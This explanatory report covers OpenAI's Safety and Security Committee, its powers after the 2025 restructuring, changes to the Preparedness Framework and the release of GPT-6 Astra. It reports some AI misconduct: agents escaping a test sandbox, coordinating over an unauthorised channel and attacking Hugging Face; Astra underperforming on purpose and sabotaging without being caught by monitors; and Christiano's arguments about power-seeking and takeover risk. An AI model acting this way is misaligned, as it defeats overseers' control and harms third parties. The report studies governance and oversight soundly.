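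The committee now relied more on reports for its information. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular technical assessments of current and future models, as well as reports on problems after release. This was better than occasional presentations, especially because the committee would hear about models still in development. But management would prepare the briefings, and OpenAI did not define a "major" release or announce that the committee could commission its own tests.

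The committee would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. That could matter more than the formal briefings if those employees could speak candidly. A researcher might tell Kolter that a test had been too easy, while management might report only that the model had passed it. OpenAI did not specify whether managers would attend these conversations or choose who took part.

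### The review of o1

The only model OpenAI named as having gone through the committee's review in 2024 was o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI described the review in two sentences. The committee examined the safety and security criteria for launching o1 and the results of the model's safety evaluations. The full board also took part in reviewing the safety assessment.

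The committee therefore looked at how OpenAI had set the standard as well as whether o1 met it. This is more useful than only checking a score, because a model can pass a weak test. But OpenAI did not publish the committee's questions, its conclusion or any request for further work. The launch went ahead, which could have followed either a careful review that found no serious problem or a quick one.

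OpenAI's o1 model is a poor test of the new arrangements because the company released a preview version on 12 September, four days before it announced the committee's new membership and powers. According to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*, the members had examined the model before its release. If so, they probably did it while Altman, Taylor and the remaining staff were still on the committee, and before OpenAI had announced that the committee could delay a release.

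The new committee was in place by the time OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December. The American and British AI safety institutes tested the model and published their methods and findings. Experts from the National Security Agency helped the American institute with its cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health helped with its biological tests. According to NIST, the institutes found that o1 performed about as well as comparison models in the three areas they tested, with some exceptions. Outsiders can therefore examine part of the evidence about o1's capabilities, but not how the committee weighed it.

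### Objections to the new committee

Some observers, including Heise online, questioned how the committee could be independent when all four of its members also sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI described it as an "independent Board oversight committee", meaning that it was separate from management rather than from the company. None of the four was an OpenAI employee.

This narrower claim is reasonable. Companies commonly use committees of outside directors to check executives' work, and a committee can exercise the board's authority because its members sit on the board. A panel of complete outsiders would have been more independent, but OpenAI might have given it only an advisory role. The four directors still owed duties to OpenAI and had strong reasons to want it to succeed in September 2024, when, according to TIME, the company was seeking investment that could value it at $150 billion.

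A separate concern was that Altman stayed on the full board, where he could vote on anything the committee referred to it, and still ran the company whose leaders would brief the committee. OpenAI's announcement did not directly address this. Its promise of regular contact between the committee and safety staff partly answered it, by giving members a source of information besides senior management. OpenAI's broader defence was that most of the board's directors were independent, so Altman could not overrule the committee alone. He would have needed at least four allies, and the committee's members could first have argued their case to the other directors.

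The committee also had no duty to report to the public. OpenAI promised periodic safety briefings for the full board, but no public account of the committee's meetings, requests or disagreements. On transparency, the company pointed to its system cards and promised to find more ways to explain its work. System cards help outsiders judge a model, but they don't show whether the committee challenged management's decision to release it. OpenAI could have published how many reviews the committee carried out and whether it had asked for more tests or a delay, while withholding details of security weaknesses that could help attackers.

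The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wanted oversight from outside the company, and had written in May that without it "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". Altman had called for AI regulation. But TIME noted that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have made safety protocols mandatory for developers, while more than 30 of its current and former employees publicly supported the bill.

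## How has the Safety and Security Committee changed since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring?

The Safety and Security Committee had four members when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and has had five since Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Its place in the organization changed more than its powers. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, while a separate company, OpenAI Group PBC, owns the models it oversees. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee will keep its power to stop a release.

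### From one board to two

Until 28 October 2025 the nonprofit's board managed the whole business. Since then the company has had its own board. The Foundation appoints that board's directors, and can remove them, through special shares called Class N stock. The Foundation started with about 26 per cent of the ordinary shares, worth roughly $130 billion, according to OpenAI.

The committee stayed with the Foundation, whose directors owe their duties to its charitable mission. But this left the committee outside the company, with no automatic authority over the company's staff. To address this, the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

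### What the two states required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, reviewed the restructuring for about a year before agreeing not to oppose it, under nearly the same conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

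Those last words would let the committee stop a more dangerous model even if managers revised the Preparedness Framework to raise a threshold so that the model could pass. Like OpenAI's 2024 announcement, neither state's document mentions halting a training run or the use of a model inside the company, but the committee might be able to require such a step as a safety measure.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But the Foundation must now tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and it must promptly send the state the contract with the company and any material amendments. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. These notice requirements are weaker than a requirement for consent,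 but removing the halting power altogether would break OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" it, and California could take that dispute to court in San Francisco.

California's memorandum also requires members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet the state twice a year, and senior managers of the company to be available every quarter. It does not entitle the state to regular meetings with the safety committee.

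The chair of the committee must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This clause does not entitle the chair to information that managers withhold from the company's board. California's memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't require the Foundation to keep him.

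Most of these terms have no end date. California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and Delaware's announcement includes no expiry date. The Foundation's control of the company is less secure because it lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock, which the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially reduces the stock's rights. California can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

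Two documents that would show exactly what the committee can do remain unpublished: the contract with the company, and a resolution that the nonprofit's directors adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the committee's new powers. The resolution would probably show whether the committee can delay a release without the full board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three lawyers at advocacy groups, called on OpenAI to publish it.

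Without them, outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's charter doesn't define the phrase. Kolter reads it broadly, and told the Associated Press that his committee's concerns range from bioweapons and cyberattacks to chatbots' effect on people's mental health. It is less clear whether the phrase covers OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. In a follow-up on the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had reviewed that contract.

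### The overlap between the boards

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. As of December 2026, nine of its eleven directors do. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

OpenAI chose this overlap to advance its mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn about the company's plans at first hand, and managers are unlikely to get contradictory orders from two groups with mostly the same members.

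The drawback is that the Foundation controls the company mainly through its power to replace the directors, and the people who hold that power would have to replace themselves. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the power would be close to meaningless if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. His criticism was fair at the time, but Kolter has since testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model.

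The overlap between the two boards should do the least harm on safety issues. OpenAI Group's directors usually balance profit against public benefit, but on safety and security issues the charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who sits on both boards therefore has the same duty on each when such an issue comes up.

Someone still has to decide whether a question is about safety. Suppose managers want to release a model a week before a competitor does, and the safety staff want that week for more tests. The directors can consider the lost sales if they treat this as a scheduling decision, but not if they treat it as a safety decision. Directors who spend much of their time on the company's finances may be slower to see the safety question, even if they act in good faith. California requires shared directors to take annual training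 on their duties to each board, which may help, although the company's own compliance chief provides it with outside lawyers.

Shareholders can also remove shared directors from the company's board. This does not affect Kolter and Christiano, who do not sit on it. Not For Private Gain points out that removal takes a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three people on a board of nine. This would be difficult for now. If the Foundation still held 26 per cent and every share voted, removing a director against its wishes would take about 90 per cent of the remaining shares. It would become easier if the Foundation sold shares or new issues diluted its stake.

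Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board still face some financial pressure, because the Foundation's wealth depends on the company. Besides its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. Neither Kolter nor Christiano would receive that money personally, so they face less pressure than a shareholder would, but their votes could still affect the value of their charity's endowment.

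### Paul Christiano's appointment

Both states gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but neither met the requirement because both also joined the company's board. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, Christiano became a Foundation director, a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

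Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires only two directors outside the company's board. California's condition is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI's own description of the promise, that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, fits the stricter reading. Nobody seems to have been concerned by the distinction. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the restructuring's first year, counts the condition as met, though it calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests the motive was public relations.

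The timing supports some of that suspicion, since OpenAI was then facing heavy criticism over security failures. But the Foundation chose an outspoken critic of the industry and put him on the committee that reviews OpenAI's models, when it could have met a deadline by asking an existing director to give up a seat on the company's board.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He was also formerly a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He is now a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he worked there and at its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, on testing the most advanced models, including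 for capabilities that affect national security.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, but warned that these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

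Christiano argued that AI may soon automate AI research, with each improvement producing better automated researchers who make further improvements. OpenAI had predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it might take anywhere from several months to several years. If the feedback proved strong enough, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade. He also argued that because developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, an agent might learn to seek power, resist human control and hide what it has done if doing so earns more reward. Rapid progress would make that problem harder to solve and leave less time to work on it.

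He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify. He believed that OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially, including by slowing development where necessary, but that reaching an acceptable level of risk would also require governments to coordinate.

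Christiano, a sitting member of the committee, has remained outspoken. At a public lecture in November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The increase from 4 per cent may partly reflect a different question or a loose estimate. He also said of some of AI companies' work on algorithms, which matters to their competitive position, "I think they should stop that right now". His colleagues on the committee have been far more guarded.

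### The conflict of interest

Christiano kept his government job when he joined OpenAI's board, and the government centre he advises tests OpenAI's models. The day after his appointment was announced, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), reported that this double role had raised concerns about a conflict of interest and that the US government had not formally responded. The article wrongly called him the head of the centre, but the objection also applies to an adviser. An official who helps judge a company's models should not also have a duty to help that company succeed, because he could go easy on it or be hard on its competitors.

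The Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal from evaluations is the more important part, because if he had stood aside only from OpenAI's tests, he could still have seen unpublished results for models from Anthropic or Google. Recusal from every evaluation deals with favouritism towards OpenAI and with most of the risk to its competitors.

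A recusal doesn't remove any confidential knowledge of other companies' models that Christiano may already have from his earlier government work. The footnote also covers only his government role, so it doesn't address what he should do if the committee discusses a test that CAISI ran on an OpenAI model, or a disagreement between the company and the centre. The government also loses an experienced evaluator's help on the tests he knows best, while OpenAI's committee gains much of that expertise.

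### The committee in December 2026

OpenAI has announced no departures from the committee since the restructuring, and Christiano's is the only announced arrival. Its five members are:

| Member | On the committee since | Votes on the company's board? | Most relevant experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | No, observer | Robustness and security of machine-learning models |
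| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Yes | Running technology companies |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes | Cybersecurity and intelligence |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Yes | Corporate law and crisis management |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No, observer | AI alignment and government testing of models |

The evidence of continued membership is weakest for Seligman. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) mentions the committee in its profiles of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Kolter but not in hers. However, the *OpenAI Foundation* page on the reference site Longterm Wiki still listed her as a member in March 2026, and the Associated Press counted four members after the restructuring, which is consistent with the group OpenAI named in 2024. Neither Vélez nor Vince is known to have joined.

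Christiano's arrival adds the most to the committee's expertise because he is the only member whose career has focused on whether a model will pursue goals its developers never intended. The committee still has no specialist in biological or chemical weapons.

The restructuring has had a smaller effect on the committee's independence. Three of the five members also vote on the company's board, compared with three of four before. If all five members vote, Kolter and Christiano need one other member's vote to order a delay. Business ties also matter to independence. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement with California. Those shares could make OpenAI's faster growth more valuable to him, though they don't show that he has voted differently on safety.

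A lack of staff may constrain the committee more than its membership does. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire people. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and operations, but still had no chief executive.

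Under California's memorandum, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So a lack of staff would reflect the directors' choices more than any weakness in the agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, hinted at his priorities when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. Asked about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

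### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, describes about 1,200 agents exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

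One warning came on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Another came on 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

The committee's best-known power, over model releases, was of little use here because OpenAI had not released the models. If the committee had known about the June warning, it could have used its authority over development practices to ask for the monitors to be switched on or for a better-isolated test environment. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. If nobody had, the reporting arrangements that OpenAI promised in 2024 had failed. Otherwise, the committee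 would have to explain why it let the tests continue.

OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. That is the committee's job, but it means three or four members are partly judging their own oversight. The only exception is Christiano, who joined after the attack. Outside investigators provide another check. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is examining the incident, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents in October.

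Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents when Christiano joined. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, citing TechCrunch, also reported that OpenAI had not answered a question about Kolter's view of its approach to safety. Kolter has previously cited the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings, which gives him a reason to be discreet. But he discussed the committee's requests for delays in testimony under oath, so confidentiality need not prevent every general statement. In his own statement, Christiano cited the incidents as evidence that the danger of agents undermining human control was no longer just theoretical.

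In October, three safety researchers wrote to the committee a week after OpenAI fired them. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that tests AI models, during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said their dealings with outsiders fell within their jobs. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

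The letter gives only the researchers' side of the dismissals, but its warning to the committee doesn't depend on who was right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. The committee has no known staff of its own and relies on regular contact with OpenAI's safety teams to check what managers tell it. If those employees now fear for their jobs, Kolter and Christiano may never hear about a bad test result that they have the expertise to recognise.

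## What part did OpenAI's board and committee play in revising the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI's managers can rewrite the Preparedness Framework without asking the board or the Safety and Security Committee. The directors can reverse a rewrite, but there is no public sign that they have done so, or that any director proposed or amended a change. The evidence that the committee has used its powers is about model releases.

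### The Safety Advisory Group and the chain of decisions

Both published versions of the framework use the same basic decision process. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees from across the company, makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. Changes to the framework itself go through the same process as decisions about a particular model.

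Under version 2, which OpenAI issued in April 2025, the group first reviews a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" capability creates a new route with no real precedent. For a model that crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones. It also decides whether the framework covers a borderline model.

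The group has plenty of expertise and access to information but little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group is instructed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

A member of the group who thinks managers are about to set a threshold too high can object, but the chair can overrule the objection, and the chief executive can overrule the chair. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so a director who asked for the record might find the objection there. The directors are last in this chain and are the only people in it who don't answer to the chief executive.

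### The beta of December 2023

OpenAI published the first version of the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, 19 days after Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo became the company's only directors. It did not form the Safety and Security Committee until five months later.

On paper, these three directors had firm rights to information. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team would send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board. A team that wanted to change the framework had to draft the new wording and summarise the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group's chair would send this case to leadership and the board at the same time. Leadership would make the final decision, but the board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

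OpenAI would also send documents to the board without being asked and consult it on appointments to the Safety Advisory Group. The board could ask for independent audits of test results.

The process did not give the directors a vote before a change took effect. OpenAI illustrated it with two hypothetical cases, one about a highly persuasive model and the other about a forecast of critical cyber capabilities. In both, the chief executive or leadership approves a plan and the board does not overrule it. The directors' normal role was to review the documents and intervene only if something was wrong.

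No public evidence shows what the three directors contributed to the beta. They had so little time that managers probably wrote most of it. The directors may have asked for the reporting rights, since their predecessors had just lost their seats in a dispute partly about whether the chief executive kept the board informed. But managers could have offered those rights for the same reason.

### Version 2, April 2025

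By 15 April 2025, when OpenAI issued version 2, the board had grown to ten members, going by announced arrivals and departures. They were Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Kolter chaired the Safety and Security Committee, whose other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

The board now had an AI safety researcher and a committee that could delay releases, but the framework guaranteed the directors less than before.

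| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive or designate |
| Who reviews decisions | Board | Safety and Security Committee |
| Who may reverse them | Board | Board |
| How the framework changes | Same chain, with a written case for and against | Same chain, with a review at least once a year |
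| What directors receive | Monthly reports and a copy of each case | "Visibility into processes" and any reports they require |
| Say in the group's membership | Consulted on appointments | None mentioned |
| Directors in office | 3 | 10 |
| Committee members | No committee | 4 |

In September 2024, OpenAI had separately promised the committee regular technical reports and briefings on major releases. These could have replaced the monthly reports, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. But the monthly reports were to come from the team that ran the tests, whereas company leaders would give the briefings. Directors would also have to know that a document existed before they could ask for it.

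OpenAI had promised in the same announcement that the committee would approve a unified framework with clear criteria for releasing a model. Version 2 partly fits that description, because it links thresholds, reports and safeguards to decisions about release. If it was the promised framework, the committee should have approved it, but OpenAI did not record any approval in the text. Whether or not the committee approved version 2, the rules for later changes don't require its consent.

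#### Persuasion

Version 2 removed persuasion from the framework. Under the beta, a model was rated "high" risk if it could write content as persuasive as that of someone who could change opinion across a country. OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards lowered its risk to "medium".

OpenAI made the change because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many of these risks need solutions across society. It planned to deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

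The definition is a reasonable way to focus a document about catastrophes, and few persuasive messages kill anyone directly. But limits on campaigning and investigations mostly take effect after a model is on sale, whereas the old threshold could have prevented the sale. The change also removed persuasion from the reports that the Safety Advisory Group bases its advice on. The committee could still ask about persuasion, but the framework no longer required anyone to test for it.

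#### The clause on rivals

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

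The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from another. The objection is that it makes a rival's recklessness a reason for OpenAI to take more risk, and small adjustments by several companies could together add a great deal of risk. The public acknowledgement does restrain OpenAI, but the Safety Advisory Group and leadership judge whether the conditions have been met, and the directors have no vote unless they step in. Anthropic, by contrast, requires its board and its trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of reasoning.

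Competitors' models can also influence ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's safeguards, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from comparable models other companies have already released. OpenAI did not promise to announce when this affects a recommendation, so a director would have to look for it in the group's reasoning.

#### Other changes in strictness

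Version 2 also replaced the beta's fixed limit on releases, a "medium" risk score, with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said its old method, rerunning capability tests with safeguards in place, was flawed. That is a fair point, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in such a test even if a determined user could get round the refusals. But the new standard relies more on managers' judgement, which makes it more important that someone checks that judgement.

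Several other changes made the framework looser. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, gave safety drills a lower priority, and replaced a promise of independent audits with outside tests where it considers them warranted and feasible. The beta also required new tests whenever the effective computing power used in training more than doubled. Version 2 focuses on tests before deployment and adds tests during development if forecasts justify them.

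Some changes made the framework stricter. Self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research, became a separate category. A model with High cyber capabilities now needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI could use it on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI also lowered part of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the beta, a model met that part if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Under version 2, it only had to do so in many well-protected critical systems. This is still a very high bar, but a model can realistically reach it.

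OpenAI wrote that, for every Critical capability, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not specify them in version 2. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap, which became important in 2026.

#### Signs of the directors' influence

OpenAI announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it thanked internal teams, outside researchers and other companies, but no directors. The changelog's item on governance describes the Safety Advisory Group and leadership but does not mention the committee. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described the committee's job as oversight of "major model releases", which would not necessarily include revisions to the framework.

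Companies seldom thank their directors in technical documents, so the lack of thanks here is weak evidence that the committee stayed out of the revision. Kolter had the expertise to question the new thresholds and may well have done so in private. But no published minutes, interview or testimony links him or any other director to the removal of persuasion, the clause on rivals or any other change.

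### The unfinished rewrite of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate framework for its legal duties. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, which restores part of what OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but in a weaker form. OpenAI set no levels for this risk, called its approach exploratory and again preferred monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

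The committee has a clearer right to see changes to this legal document than to the Preparedness Framework. Managers must present material updates to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and must publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework contains no such duties. It also refers only to "the Board", so it is unclear which of OpenAI's two boards can reverse a decision.

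On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also revise the Preparedness Framework because of the Hugging Face attack and because Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated to 2023. That is true of its decision-making chain but understates how much OpenAI changed in 2025.

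OpenAI gave little detail about the new version. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that the framework would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current text. The most definite change was already in force. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) that gives its more capable models access to tools. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said monitoring had been missing earlier because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work requires.

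OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed, but did not mention the board or the committee. At the time, the Foundation had ten directors, and the committee still had the same four members. Paul Christiano joined them three weeks later, early enough to influence the rewrite if the committee reviews drafts. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to deployment, but no third version of the framework was publicly known by early December.

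It is also unclear who is preparing the evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. Under the beta, this team was to draft proposed changes and report to the board every month. If OpenAI has disbanded it, the directors have lost what was once meant to be their most direct source of technical information, and even if the team remains, version 2 doesn't promise them its reports.

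### How GPT-6 Astra reached release

Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, and OpenAI released it less than a month after first raising the possibility of that classification. The public record of that month shows most of the process, but not who made each decision.

After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests showed that Astra had these capabilities. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used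 two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have received these results and judged that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements but allowed other work to continue. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

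Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads the rule about halting development, which applies until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it specified them in August, when it required isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and constant monitoring. But the company announced these measures in blog posts, and the examples of safeguards in version 2 are for High capabilities. OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected, though it did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and it did not do so.

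In effect, OpenAI set the standard for its most dangerous class of models outside the framework, while using that standard to judge Astra, a model it wanted to release. A challenge from the directors would have been most useful on a revision this important. They could have asked OpenAI to publish the standard before testing Astra against it.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set hard tasks that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, did so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The Safety Advisory Group should have weighed this evidence in a Safeguards Report and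 then advised leadership.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The safeguards had at least one known weakness, which OpenAI disclosed that day in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI noted that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break safety rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

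The committee's four members could have delayed Astra's release or required stronger safeguards. Christiano, the member best placed to question the monitoring results, did not join until six days after the release. In its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not attribute any decision to the committee, the board or the Safety Advisory Group. The committee may have approved the release, imposed the limits on access or only received a briefing.

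### Releases delayed or refused

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release or made one safer. He later testified that it had twice formally requested a delay, which is the best evidence that the committee has used its power.

Kolter's testimony was specific and given under oath, and it shows that the committee has not approved everything put before it. But a request is weaker than an order, and the number alone doesn't establish whether managers agreed, how long any delay lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. It also doesn't link the committee to a revision of the framework.

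OpenAI has attributed its delays to the company as a whole. It acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. By "unilaterally" he presumably meant without waiting for competitors. His statement does not show whether managers chose to slow down or the committee insisted on it.

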